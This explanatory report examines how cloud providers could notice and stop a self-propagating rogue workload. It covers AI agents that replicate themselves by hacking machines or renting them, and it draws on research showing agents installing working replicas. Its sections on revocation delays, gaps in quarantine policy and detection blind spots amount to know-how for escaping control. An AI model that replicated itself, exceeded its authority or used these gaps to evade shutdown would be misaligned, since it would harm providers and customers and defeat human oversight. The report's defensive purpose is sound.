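# What cloud providers can do to halt a self-propagating rogue workload

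## What is a self-propagating rogue workload, and what does it need from a cloud?

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computers over the internet. Customers order a machine through a web page or from a program of their own, use it for an hour or for years, and pay for the time. The largest providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds are newer, smaller firms that mainly rent out the chips used to run AI models. A workload is any program or group of programs that a customer runs on a provider's computers, such as a shop's website or a weather simulation.

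A self-propagating rogue workload is software that runs on a cloud provider's computers without authorization from any accountable person and starts further copies of itself. An accountable person is someone the provider could find and hold responsible for what the software does. The copies must also be able to copy themselves, so a program that starts a hundred helpers on other machines is not self-propagating if each helper only does calculations and then stops.

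Malware has copied itself across networks for decades. A newer worry is AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out with software tools. In tests, such agents have broken into machines and installed working replicas, according to Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have broken into other people's systems and broken out of containment, but that full escape was still hypothetical in October 2026. An AI workload that spread through public clouds with nobody in charge of it would come closest to full escape.

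Not everyone accepts the word "rogue". ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, who says that the agents behind that summer's incidents did what their training had rewarded, inside badly secured test environments. A provider doesn't have to settle that argument, because the definition depends on authority, not motive. A program that spreads because of a careless instruction occupies the same machines as one pursuing its own aim.

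### Four things that resemble it

The most common lookalike is a runaway script. A programmer writes a loop that should start ten machines but, because of a mistake, starts a thousand. The customer who gets the bill wants the script stopped and can stop it. The same is true when a company authorises an AI agent to rent computers and the agent exceeds its budget, because the company is still responsible for the agent. But if the agent opens an account its owner doesn't know about, or the owner loses the means to stop it, the provider has no one to contact who can shut it down.

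A worm is a closer comparison. The US government definition, given in IADC Lexicon's *Worm*, is a self-contained program that replicates itself and uses a network to spread. An ordinary worm gets onto each new machine through a security flaw. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that it relies on a fixed set of flaws its makers chose in advance, so patching them has been enough to interrupt its spread. A rogue workload may be a worm, but it need not be. It can also spread by renting machines, which patching can't prevent because cloud providers rent to the public.

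In a botnet, infected machines act together under remote direction. The *Botnet* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a criminal who infects, organises and manages them. Investigators can look for that person and for the command server that sends the machines instructions. A rogue workload, however, may have no operator, and each of its copies may keep running without instructions.

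### From login to running machine

The steps in an ordinary order help show how a workload could spread through a cloud by renting capacity. AWS publishes these steps in detail. Other providers follow much the same sequence under different names, though their sign-up checks vary.

The customer first opens an account. AWS asks for an email address, a password, contact details, a payment method with a billing address, and a phone number to which it sends a code. Activation usually takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours. The standard requirements don't include an identity document, although accounts based in India may face further verification. According to the guide to AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a new customer there can sign in before the payment step but can't use any services until activation is complete.

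The customer now holds a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves who is making a request. The email address and password from sign-up belong to the "root" user, whose requests AWS almost always allows within the account. For daily work, the customer creates identities with fewer permissions. These use either long-term keys, which work until someone revokes them, or temporary credentials, which expire after minutes or hours.

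The customer then orders an instance, which is one rented virtual computer, through the control plane, the provider's interface for creating, changing and deleting resources. According to AWS's *RunInstances*, the request must specify a disk image, the template from which the machine will start, and the number of machines. Ordering a hundred machines instead of one only requires changing that number. The customer can also specify a machine size and a place in their private network, but AWS fills in defaults for much of what they leave out.

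AWS's *How IAM works* describes two checks that its identity and access management (IAM) system makes before AWS acts on the order. IAM first matches the credential to a person or application that the account trusts. It then compares the details of the request, including the action, the resource, the sender's network address and the time, with the account's policies, which are written lists of permissions. AWS refuses requests by default, so some policy must allow every part of the request. A single explicit denial overrides any number of permissions, so a defender can block a misused identity by adding one rule, without finding and removing each of its permissions.

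If the request passes, the control plane finds a physical computer with spare capacity, allocates a network connection, prepares a disk, generates credentials and applies firewall rules, according to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*. When the instance reaches the "running" state, the customer can log in and start a program.

The machine also needs an address. Every instance on EC2, the AWS service that rents out machines, gets a private address for use inside the customer's own network. It can also have a public address from Amazon's pool for use on the open internet. AWS's *Networking in Amazon EC2* explains that this public address lasts only until the customer stops or deletes the instance. A customer who wants a lasting address can reserve one. *Amazon EC2 instance IP addressing* adds that pooled addresses do not belong to the customer's account and return to the pool after use.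 So an outsider who complains about an address has to give the time as well, or the provider may look up the wrong customer.

Programs often place these orders instead of people. A website may start extra machines when traffic rises, and it needs its own credential to do so. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* describes the usual arrangement. The customer creates a role, lists the actions it permits, and attaches it to the instance. Programs on the instance then fetch temporary credentials. AWS makes each new set available at least five minutes before the old one expires, so the programs keep their access as long as the role stays in place.

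If the role permits launching instances, a program on the machine can propagate itself by sending the same request that its owner sent and having the new machine load the program's own files. This requires no break-in and no human action. Within a single account, the role's permissions and AWS's limits on the rate of requests and of new resources restrict how far the workload can spread. To spread further, it needs another identity.

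Once an instance is running, it no longer depends on the control plane, the interface that created it. AWS assigns the running instance to the "data plane", the part of a service that does the actual work, and keeps the two planes separate for reliability. Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS*, guidance from an AWS customer, explains that the EC2 control plane can fail or be shut off without affecting machines that are already running. A defender who blocks a rogue workload from the control plane therefore stops it from launching more machines but doesn't take away the ones it already has.

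### What it needs, and who can refuse

The walk through one order covers most of what a rogue workload needs. If the workload is an AI agent, it also needs a model.

| Need | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|
| A host to run on | The cloud provider; on a hacked machine, also the customer who rents it |
| An identity, its own or a stolen one | The provider at sign-up, and the email and phone companies on which sign-up relies; for a stolen credential, the customer it belongs to |
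| Money, or computing that someone else pays for | Card issuers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges; the victim, once they see the bill |
| A network path | The provider, which assigns addresses and carries the traffic; the networks beyond it |
| A model, for an AI agent | The company that hosts the model; if the model runs on the workload's own machines, whoever controls those machines |

The provider appears in most rows, so it is a natural place to look for a way to halt such a workload. It is probably weakest on money. A provider can see that a card works, but the bank is better placed to tell whose money it is. Cloud companies also commonly bill after use, so they discover a failed payment only after the machine has done its work. For small machines, a free trial may remove the need for money altogether, but AI chips are expensive and providers seldom give them away.

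Withholding also gets harder with time. A provider can turn down a new account with one decision about one applicant. Once the workload is running, it may hold several identities at several companies, and each party in the table can see only its own part of the operation.

### Three ways of being in a cloud

Who can refuse, and who would want to, depends above all on how the workload came to be there.

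In the own-account case, the workload has opened an account itself, using false, borrowed or bought details to pass the sign-up checks. It pays its bills, and there is no victim inside the account to complain. However, the provider has complete control over the account and can close it without harming an innocent customer.

In the stolen-host case, the workload runs at a victim's expense. It may use a stolen credential to order new machines through the control plane, as criminals do in cryptojacking, the mining of cryptocurrency on computers that someone else owns or pays for. Or it may run on an existing machine that it has hacked, in which case it doesn't need to send the control plane any requests and the provider has less to notice. Either way, the victim has a reason to help. But the victim also has a legitimate business running on the same account, perhaps on the same machine, and a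 provider that shuts everything down will shut down that business too.

In the willing-customer case, a customer knows what the workload is and wants it there, whether for profit, out of conviction or from curiosity. This case fits the definition less neatly, because an identifiable person has agreed to the workload's presence. But the customer can only authorize what runs in their own account, and nobody has authorized the copies that the workload starts elsewhere. This may be the most awkward of the three cases for the provider, because the customer uses a real name, pays the bill, will object to a shutdown and may start the program again.

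Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on technological risks, described the first two situations to ABC News. He said that an AI system on outside hardware would either be paying for its service or be running without the knowledge of the people paying, so nobody could unplug it. The company that built the system could not, but the cloud provider still owns the hardware and can cut the power. It is less certain that the provider would notice the workload and be willing to act. A single workload could also be in all three positions at once, with copies in its own account, on hacked machines and under a sympathiser's protection, so closing one account would not affect the other copies.

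### Where the model runs

Who can shut down an AI agent also depends on the distinction between the agent and the language model it uses. The model consists of its weights, billions of numbers fixed during training. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights fill a terabyte. The instructions, notes and tools that distinguish one agent from another using the same model can fit into a few small files.

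An API-dependent replicator copies only those files. To choose each step, it sends a query over the internet to a model hosted by a company, through an interface called an API. It can run on the cheapest instance available, but every decision depends on the company's computers and on a credential the company issued. If the company revokes the credential or refuses the queries, all the copies that use it stop at once, on any cloud, and no one has to find them first.

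A weight-carrying replicator copies or downloads the model as well, and runs it on each new host or group of hosts. It needs either stolen weights or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Guan and colleagues built a worm of this kind for a sealed test network. When it took over a machine with a suitable graphics chip, it installed a model there, and infected machines too small to run a model sent their queries to machines that had one. The worm used no company's API, so a vendor had nothing to monitor or revoke. Guan and colleagues stress that the network also had no single point whose removal would stop the spread. Defenders have to reach the machines running such a workload to switch it off.

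An agent that runs through a company's API can still create copies that run on open-weight models. In Palisade's tests, The Decoder reported, agents built on Claude and GPT could not access their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, on the target machine instead. Anthropic or OpenAI could have cut off the parent's API access at any time, but neither company had any control over the replica once it was running.

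A company can cut off a workload that uses its model through an API, but it first has to recognise the workload's queries among those of ordinary customers. Even then, an agent with a second credential, or an account at a rival company, can carry on. Many firms also host the same open-weight models, so an agent refused by one may just move its queries to another. A workload that carries its own model weights avoids all of these refusals, but it needs AI chips wherever it runs, and those are among the most expensive hardware that cloud providers rent out.

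## How does a provider notice such a workload?

A provider watches its customers mostly from outside their machines. It knows who ordered a machine, what the machine costs and which addresses the machine contacts. It also hears from people the machine has harmed. It usually needs the customer's permission to see what a program is doing inside the machine.

The provider receives some of the signals below by default. Others exist only if the customer turns them on, and a workload that has opened its own account has no reason to do that.

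| Signal | What the provider has by default | What the customer must switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse reports | Complaints from anyone, customer or not | Nothing |
| Traffic and DNS records | Traffic patterns across its network | Analysis of the account's own connections and name lookups, as in Amazon GuardDuty |
| Control-plane logs | A record of requests, and some comparison across accounts | Alerts about unusual requests, as in GuardDuty or Google's Security Command Center |
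| Spending and quotas | Billing records and quota requests | Billing alerts |
| Decoy machines | Contacts with the provider's own decoys | Extra firewall rules built from those contacts |
| Memory and malware scans | Little or nothing from inside the machine | Google's VM Threat Detection, GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring, Microsoft Defender for Servers |

### An abuse report, from complaint to notice

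Suppose a university's network administrator finds that a machine with an Amazon IP address tried to guess passwords on her servers all night. According to AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs*, she can complain through a web form or by email, even if she isn't a customer. She should include the type of abuse, the dates and times with their time zone, the IP addresses and ports at both ends, and log extracts. AWS has no API for these reports, so a site under attack from hundreds of addresses has to email a spreadsheet.

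An automatic message confirms receipt of the report. AWS's Trust & Safety team then reviews it and may ask for more detail. The team identifies the customer partly by checking which address was active at the time of the attack, according to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*. It emails a notice to the account's primary contact, and to the security contact if the customer has named one. The notice includes the complaint, sometimes with the administrator's log extracts. AWS's *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports* tells customers to look in the notice for instance IDs, addresses and times, then to stop or isolate the machine, change its credentials and rebuild it from a clean image.

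The customer replies with what they have done about the activity or explains why it was not abusive. If they miss the deadline set in the notice, AWS may act against the machine or the account. The administrator gets an email when the team has resolved the case, but AWS will not tell her whose machine it was. AWS promises no resolution time and asks her not to report the same problem again while she waits.

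This procedure suits a customer who is a victim, because the notice may be the first they hear of the intruder. If the workload opened its own account, the notice goes to the email address it supplied at sign-up. That alerts the workload to the complaint and perhaps to the evidence behind it, possibly before AWS has restricted anything. A customer who is willingly running the workload can write back and dispute the complaint.

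Complaints also depend on somebody being harmed. AWS divides abuse into prohibited content, such as a phishing page, and harmful network activity, such as password guessing. Outsiders have nothing to report if a workload pays for the machines it rents and attacks nobody.

### Traffic, name lookups and decoys

A workload that spreads by breaking into machines has to find them first, and the search leaves traces. AWS runs a network of decoys called MadPot, which imitate servers and customer accounts. No customer uses them, so a program that contacts one is probably looking for something to attack. Most contacts prove little, however, because of the more than 100 million potential threats a day that AWS has counted at its decoys, only about 500,000 went far enough for AWS to classify them as malicious.

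AWS's Sonaris system combines the decoys' findings with summaries of traffic across the AWS network. In 2024 AWS reported that Sonaris analysed more than 200 billion events a minute and restricted unauthorized scanning within minutes. To measure the effect, AWS set up two fleets of decoys and shielded only one of them. In September 2024 the shielded fleet received 83% fewer abuse attempts than the unshielded one. Sonaris also continued to detect Dota3, a botnet that installs mining software, after the botnet changed the rate, payload and targets of its scanning that quarter.

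Those are good results against programs that scan the internet indiscriminately. But the test measured how well AWS shields machines from such programs. A provider looking for a rogue workload among its own customers has a different problem, because a workload that spreads by renting machines may never touch a decoy.

GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, monitors one customer's account more closely. The customer has to enable it in each region and pay for it after a 30-day trial. According to AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources*, GuardDuty reads the account's control-plane events, records of its machines' connections, and their DNS queries, which look up the numerical addresses for names such as example.com. It compares these with lists of known malicious domains and addresses, and looks for departures from the account's usual behaviour. It can read the DNS queries only if the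 machines use AWS's own lookup service, which is the default.

Lists of bad addresses work well against a botnet whose machines all contact a known command server. They are less useful against a new workload, or one whose copies run without outside instructions.

### Orders and bills

Every order for a machine passes through the control plane, so the provider has a record of it, but suspicious orders are hard to tell from ordinary ones. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2 and Amazon ECS* describes a campaign that began on November 2, 2025, in which attackers used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency. They first checked how many machines each account's quotas allowed and sent trial orders, which test a credential's permissions without starting a machine. Then they created 14 groups of machines, each set to start at 20 and grow to as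 many as 999. The miners were running within ten minutes of the first access.

AWS's engineers spotted the campaign because the same techniques appeared in many customers' accounts. Within an account, GuardDuty flagged the stolen credentials because requests made with them came from an unusual network and location, and were unlike the account's normal requests.

That second clue requires a history to compare with, which a victim's account has but an account the workload opened last week does not. Repetition across accounts is more promising, since copies of one program are likely to begin in similar ways. Neither clue helps when the workload has hacked an existing machine and orders nothing.

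Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* lists three early warnings of a mining attack: leaked credentials, access through an anonymizing proxy, and activity by a program's long-dormant identity. *Google Cloud outlines targeted response to cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that Google infers mining from unusual processor and memory use and from the rapid creation of machines. To detect stolen access to AI services, Google examines consumption rates, the account's standing and the circumstances of access.

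Bills tend to reveal trouble late. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes a hobbyist's agent that responded to errors by redeploying the same oversized machines for about a day before its operator noticed the charges. Criminals with stolen access to AI models have run up far larger bills, which *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) puts in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

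A provider could react sooner, because it knows what is running before it sends the bill. But a successful new customer's spending also rises suddenly.

### Scanning memory and disks

Google's VM Threat Detection comes closest to looking at the program itself. It works from the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer into virtual machines, and reads a machine's memory while the machine runs. Nothing has to run inside the machine, so malware there has little chance to interfere. According to Google Cloud, the service scans memory as soon as a customer creates a machine and every 30 minutes after that. It also copies the machine's disk and scans the copy at least once a day. The scans look for the signatures of known mining programs and malware, and for tampering with the core of the operating system.

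Google left this service off by default when it launched in 2022 to avoid false positives, according to The Record's *Google Cloud adds new cryptomining threat detection capability*. Google now turns it on automatically for customers who pay for the Premium tier of Security Command Center. The service does not cover other customers' machines, which is consistent with Mitchell's report that Google does not inspect processes inside customers' virtual machines and relies on signs from the surrounding infrastructure.

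AWS and Microsoft also leave this kind of inspection to the customer. AWS's GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring uses a software agent on the machine to report which programs run there. Microsoft has turned on a free tier of Defender for Cloud for every Azure subscription, but that tier assesses how customers have configured their resources. Microsoft says customers have to enable the Defender for Servers plan to get threat detection on the machines themselves.

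Google trusts its scanner enough to offer customers up to $1 million a year in credits for cryptocurrency mining that the scanner misses. The offer covers only customers who follow Google's security advice and run Linux machines of the types the scanner supports. It excludes several services that run customers' programs without giving them a whole virtual machine.

Mining is also unusually easy to detect, because its calculations leave recognisable patterns in memory. But a replicator that carries model weights might well use a popular open-weight model and the same free software that thousands of companies use to run it. A signature based on those files would flag those companies too. Defenders would need to capture a copy of the workload and find some part of it that nobody else uses.

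### What the provider does not look at

AWS wrote in 2025 that some of its defensive work is probabilistic "because we never see inside customer workloads". This is partly because AWS promises, in its *Data Privacy FAQs*, not to access or use customer content without the customer's agreement. Content includes software, machine images, data and the results of computation, so a model's weights and output would both count. Account details, resource names, tags and access rules do not count, so AWS remains free to examine roughly the signals described above.

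Customers have good reasons to want a promise that their provider won't read their files. Hospitals and banks store confidential data about patients and clients on rented machines, and some customers compete with Amazon, Google or Microsoft in other businesses. A provider that routinely read their files to look for rogue programs would give them a reason to leave. It would also hold a lot of material that governments might demand. AWS says that when a government asks for customer content, it tries to redirect the request to the customer.

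The promise still allows an investigation, and AWS reserves the right in its Acceptable Use Policy to investigate any suspected violation. But an investigator needs a reason to suspect a particular account, and that reason has to come from outside the machine.

Sometimes the provider cannot inspect a workload's data. When customers encrypt traffic, the provider can see where the data went and how much was sent, but not its contents. Customers can also encrypt their disks with keys they manage themselves, and Google's scanner does not support such disks. Confidential computing keeps a machine's memory encrypted except inside the processor, so the provider can't read it, and Google's scanner cannot examine these machines. The feature is meant for customers with sensitive data, but it protects a rogue workload's memory equally well.

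All the opt-in tools depend on the customer agreeing to let the provider look inside its systems. If the workload is running on a stolen host, the victim may have turned on scanning long before the intruder arrived, but a workload with its own account is itself the customer and can leave scanning off, so the provider has only its default signals.

### Why a rogue agent's computing looks ordinary

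Running a trained model to get answers from it is called inference. A rogue agent uses it to choose its next step, and a paying customer uses it to answer shoppers' questions or write code. If both use the same model on the same chip, the machine performs the same kinds of calculation, whether or not anyone has authorized the agent.

Researchers can now tell kinds of computing apart quite well from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe to record 930 five-second traces of AI chips' electrical activity. The traces covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports a similar effort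 using readings available to software. Its data include 59 training workloads disguised as something else.

Both projects are meant to help governments check who is training large models. A provider could perhaps use such a tool to notice that a supposed web server is running a language model. But the tool would classify a rogue agent's inference and a customer's chatbot the same way, because it identifies the type of work, not who is responsible for it.

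A rogue workload is harder to notice when it is divided among accounts, since twenty accounts could look like twenty small businesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that many apparently separate cloud customers may be one actor splitting up its work.

An API-dependent replicator leaves the cloud provider with even less evidence, because its encrypted queries look like those from any firm that has added a chatbot to its website. The model company can read the queries but may not know what else the machine is doing.

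A provider is more likely to notice a rogue workload's attempts to spread than the computation it runs. Network scanning, the use of stolen credentials and bursts of new machines distinguish it from most customers' workloads, although legitimate programs also request machines automatically when demand rises.

### Ten rogue accounts in a million

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when rogue workloads are rare. If a provider has one million accounts, ten of which belong to rogue workloads, a detector that catches 99% of rogue accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones would flag about ten rogue accounts and 1,000 ordinary ones.

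| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue accounts | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Ordinary accounts | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The detector finds about ten rogue accounts and raises about a thousand false alarms, so each alarm has roughly a 1% chance of being right. Catching the 1% of rogue accounts it misses would hardly change this. To get as many true alarms as false ones, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one ordinary account in 100,000.

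It is hard to say how accurate real detectors are. AWS reported in 2025 that it had prevented more than 4 million attempted malware infections across 315,000 instances in a year, but it gave no false-positive rate. Google's description of its scanner doesn't include one either. Gargiulo and Kulp achieved 97% accuracy, which would mean about 30,000 errors in a million accounts.

Published times are also incomplete. Google's 30 minutes is the interval between memory scans, so a program that starts just after one scan can run for half an hour before the next. AWS turns new intelligence from its decoys into firewall rules within 30 minutes, for customers who have enabled that protection. AWS reported how fast the attackers moved in the November 2025 mining campaign, but didn't say how long it took to alert customers, only that it did so "quickly".

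If the illustrative provider automatically suspended every flagged account, it would shut out about a thousand innocent customers to stop ten rogue ones, and would shut out more each time the detector made new mistakes. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, a suspension shuts down the project's workloads and cuts off its users, which could close a shop or interrupt a hospital's booking system. eWeek reported that Google apologised in 2018 after its response to suspected fraud briefly shut down a customer's critical application without warning. In a more recent forum post, *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining*, the owner of an events website denies any mining and says they could no longer open the project's logs. Nobody has confirmed the owner's claims, but a customer without logs would find it hard to prove their innocence.

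False alarms would probably also be more common among customers whose ordinary activity resembles a rogue workload's, such as a start-up that suddenly rents a hundred AI chips or a security firm that scans networks. These may be some of the provider's most valuable customers.

Providers seem to understand the danger of acting on a false alarm. AWS does not apply its automatic defences when a detection is ambiguous, because they might disrupt customers' systems. Mitchell reports that Google treats suspension as a last resort and prefers to slow down the suspicious traffic.

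Combining signals makes each alarm much more likely to be correct. Suppose the same detector examined only the 1,000 accounts that had already drawn abuse reports, and all ten rogue accounts were among them. It would raise about ten true alarms and one false one, and automatic suspension would look much more reasonable. But it would miss a rogue workload that had harmed nobody, because nobody would have reported it.

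For the other alarms, a provider can have a person check each one before shutting anything down, perhaps refusing the account new machines in the meantime. At half an hour per check, the thousand or so alarms in the example would take about 500 hours. Even a single check would take longer than the ten minutes that miners needed to start running in the 2025 campaign AWS reported.

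## What does revoking credentials stop, and how fast?

Once a provider or customer notices a rogue workload, its credential is usually the quickest thing to take away. They can revoke it without first finding the workload's machines, and the workload can't order more machines without a valid credential. How well revocation works depends on the kind of credential and how many others the workload has already obtained.

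### Keys, temporary credentials and machine identities

A long-lived key is a secret that a customer creates once and copies into a program. AWS issues these keys to "IAM users", which can be people or programs. Google Cloud issues them to service accounts, which are identities for programs. Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage* states that service account keys never expire by default, although customers can limit the lifetime of new ones to between one hour and 90 days.

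A leaked key can be useful to a thief for years. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* describes an August 2026 test of 10,616 leaked AWS keys, 88% of which still worked. Among keys whose creation date the researchers could see, the median age was five years.

A program can exchange proof of its identity, such as a long-lived key, for a temporary credential. At AWS it usually does this by "assuming" a role, which means asking to act with that role's permissions. The resulting credentials last one hour by default and 12 hours at most, as do Google's access tokens for service accounts.

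Cloud customers can give a machine its own identity, using an attached role on AWS, an attached service account on Google Cloud or a managed identity on Azure. This prevents the common mistake of publishing a key along with a program's code. But any program on the machine can usually request that identity's credentials, so a workload that breaks in can keep getting new ones for as long as it stays.

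| Credential | How long it works | How to cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | Until someone disables or deletes it | Disable or delete the key |
| AWS role session | 1 hour by default, up to 12 | Deny the role's permissions, or deny sessions issued before a set time |
| Google service account key | Until someone disables or deletes it, by default | Disable or delete the key |
| Google service account token | 1 hour by default, up to 12 | Disable the service account or remove its permissions |
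| Azure access token | Usually an hour or so | Disable the identity to prevent new tokens, and remove its permissions |

The AWS root user is an exception because nobody can change its permissions, or those of certain temporary credentials it has created, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. A customer can delete a root key but can't restrict it. One in six of the 64,024 leaked keys in Truffle Security's collection was a root key. A workload that opened its own account would have the root user's password, so it could replace any non-root credential that AWS disabled.

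### Why a temporary credential can outlive its key

A cloud provider issues a temporary credential after checking a longer-lived one. Revoking the longer-lived credential prevents its holder from getting new temporary credentials, but those already issued still work.

Deleting a Google Cloud service account key does not revoke the short-lived credentials already created with it, according to *Method*, Google Cloud's reference page for deleting these keys. Google Cloud adds that customers can't invalidate a service account's tokens with the tools that invalidate human users' tokens, so they have to deal with the key and the tokens separately.

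AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that a temporary credential stays valid until it expires, but that AWS checks its permissions at every request. AWS can't recall the credential, but a defender can remove all of its permissions.

AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a way to block credentials based on when AWS issued them. Suppose an intruder assumed a role at 14:00 and the customer presses "Revoke active sessions" at 14:20. AWS attaches a rule to the role that denies every action to any session issued before about 14:20:30. The extra half-minute covers sessions that begin while the rule is spreading through AWS's systems. The intruder's next request fails, even though the credential might have had hours left.

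The rule also cuts off every legitimate user of the role, and they may lose unsaved work. They can sign in again and continue, but so can an intruder who still has a way to assume the role, because the rule ignores sessions issued after the cut-off. A program on a machine with the role attached doesn't need to ask for the role again, since AWS will supply a newer credential at the next refresh. To shut out that program, the customer has to deny all of the role's permissions or detach the role from the machine.

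Requests signed with a long-lived key carry no issue time, so the rule doesn't affect them. If a thief has used a stolen key to assume a role, the customer has to both disable the key and cut off the session, because either one gives the thief access.

### How long a change takes to spread

Large providers store copies of their identity records in many data centres, and a change takes time to reach all of them. Until it does, some servers still accept a revoked credential. AWS warns that changes to permissions may take a few minutes to take effect. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a policy change typically takes two minutes but could take seven minutes or longer.

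In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon measured how long several kinds of Google credential kept working after deletion in 2026. He deleted a key and sent three to five requests a second until they stopped succeeding. Service account keys stopped working after about five seconds, and a new type of key for Google's Gemini models after about a minute. But ordinary Google API keys, which programs use for services such as Maps and Gemini, took a median of around 16 minutes over ten trials, and nearly 23 minutes in the longest. In one trial, 79% of requests still succeeded a minute after deletion.

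Google API keys are less useful for renting machines than service account keys are, but an API-dependent replicator might well be using one to reach its model. It could continue to choose its next steps for about twenty minutes after Google accepts the key's deletion. Google closed Leon's report of this delay as "won't fix". He tested from outside Google and used few requests, so the true maximum delay could be longer.

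Even a few seconds' delay in revoking a credential may give a program time to create a replacement, though a person would struggle to act that fast. Leon cites an earlier finding by Eduard Agavriloae that a deleted AWS key worked for about four more seconds, long enough to create new credentials.

The delay can also grow when the identity system malfunctions. In December 2023, changes to users, roles and policies spread slowly while existing credentials worked normally, according to AWS status notices copied in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023). Most customers would prefer this, because their websites stayed up, but a defender trying to revoke a stolen credential that night would have had to wait longer for the change to take effect.

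### What AWS does when it finds an exposed key

AWS looks for its customers' keys in public places such as code repositories. When it finds one, it attaches a quarantine policy to the identity the key belongs to. The policy denies a set of actions but doesn't disable the key. AWS then opens a support case, emails the account's security contact and posts a notice on the customer's dashboard.

AWS explains that disabling the key could disrupt the customer's own systems. An online shop may depend on the leaked key, for example, and AWS can't tell from the leak alone what would break. So the policy blocks actions that thieves commonly use to run up bills or get more access, but still lets the customer manage existing resources.

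As of March 2026, the AWS quarantine policy has nearly 100 entries. It prevents the quarantined user from ordering or starting machines, creating users and keys, giving anyone more permissions, and changing the code of Lambda functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on demand. It also blocks requests to AI models through Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. These are the right actions to block for a workload that spreads by renting machines with a stolen key.

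AWS has added to the list as criminals have changed their methods. Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, counted about 29 new restrictions in October 2024. Several matched recent attacks in which thieves used hosted AI models at a victim's expense or mined cryptocurrency through little-known AWS services. This is a sensible way to maintain a blocklist, but a method usually harms someone before AWS blocks it.

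The quarantine policy still lets a user assume other roles, run commands on existing machines and stop the account's audit log, provided the user has permission for each, according to the cloud economist Corey Quinn in The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*. Quinn based this on reading the policy and did not demonstrate an attack. The ability to assume roles is a serious gap because the new session acts with the role's permissions, while the quarantine applies only to the user.

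AWS leaves it to the customer to deactivate a leaked key, and the customer may never do so. Among 7,590 IAM users whose leaked keys still worked, Truffle Security found 929 with a quarantine policy attached. AWS had flagged at least 112 of those 929 three or more years earlier. Some of these accounts are probably abandoned experiments whose owners no longer read the email address on file, but they would still be useful to a rogue workload looking for an identity that nobody monitors.

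Google chose instead to disable exposed service account keys from June 16, 2024, unless a customer opted out. The announcement, *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys* (Liu and Martucci, 2024), acknowledges that this could interrupt customers' production systems. However, customers can re-enable a disabled key (Google Cloud, *Disable and enable service account keys*), so the harm from a mistake is limited to an outage.

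Google's default seems better suited to stopping something that spreads by itself. A key found in a public repository is also much stronger evidence of compromise than most signals a provider receives, so automatic action will seldom affect a customer whose key is safe. It disrupts customers who leaked a key and still depend on it. A hospital in that position might reasonably prefer AWS's approach, but that approach requires someone there to read the email.

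### The race for a leaked key

Tibor Hercz, a consultant at the technology firm Xebia, created an AWS user with almost no permissions and published its key on GitHub, the code-sharing site, to see what would happen. He ran the test on March 21, 2023, according to his logs, and describes it in *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33:12 | Hercz publishes the key |
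| 12:34:19 | AWS attaches the quarantine policy |
| 12:34:32 | A stranger's program makes its first requests with the key |
| 12:35:08 | AWS emails Hercz |

AWS acted in 67 seconds, 13 seconds ahead of the stranger and faster than any human administrator could have. Hercz could not have acted on the email in time, because it arrived 36 seconds after the first hostile requests.

The test is weaker evidence of whether the quarantine works. The stranger's program asked for lists of the account's resources, and AWS refused because Hercz had given the user so few permissions. He reproduces the refusal of a request to list security certificates, and the stated reason is the missing permission. The quarantine policy doesn't cover such requests, so with an administrator's key the program could have learned what was in the account despite the quarantine.

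GitHub is also where AWS has the best chance of being quick. Hercz suspects that GitHub alerts AWS directly when it spots a key, though AWS hadn't confirmed this to him. In 2024 the security company Clutch Security left AWS keys on a wider range of sites. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports how soon attackers used them:

| Where Clutch left the key | First use by attackers |
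|---|---|
| GitHub, Docker Hub | Within minutes |
| PyPI, Pastebin, Postman Community | Within hours |
| GitLab, Crates.io, public GitHub Gists, JSFiddle, Stack Overflow, Reddit, Quora | 1 to 5 days |
| npm, private GitHub Gists | Not used during the test |

Attackers often logged in to the test accounts before AWS's alerts arrived. They looked around, gave themselves more permissions and tried to start expensive computing jobs. Clutch sells protection for this kind of credential, so it stood to benefit from alarming results, but its most alarming figures agree with Hercz's.

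Both tests are dated, because they measured the scripts that thieves were running in 2023 and 2024. Thieves probably took longer to find keys on some sites because few of them searched there. An AI agent that can read a forum post or a dataset as easily as a code repository might find those keys sooner.

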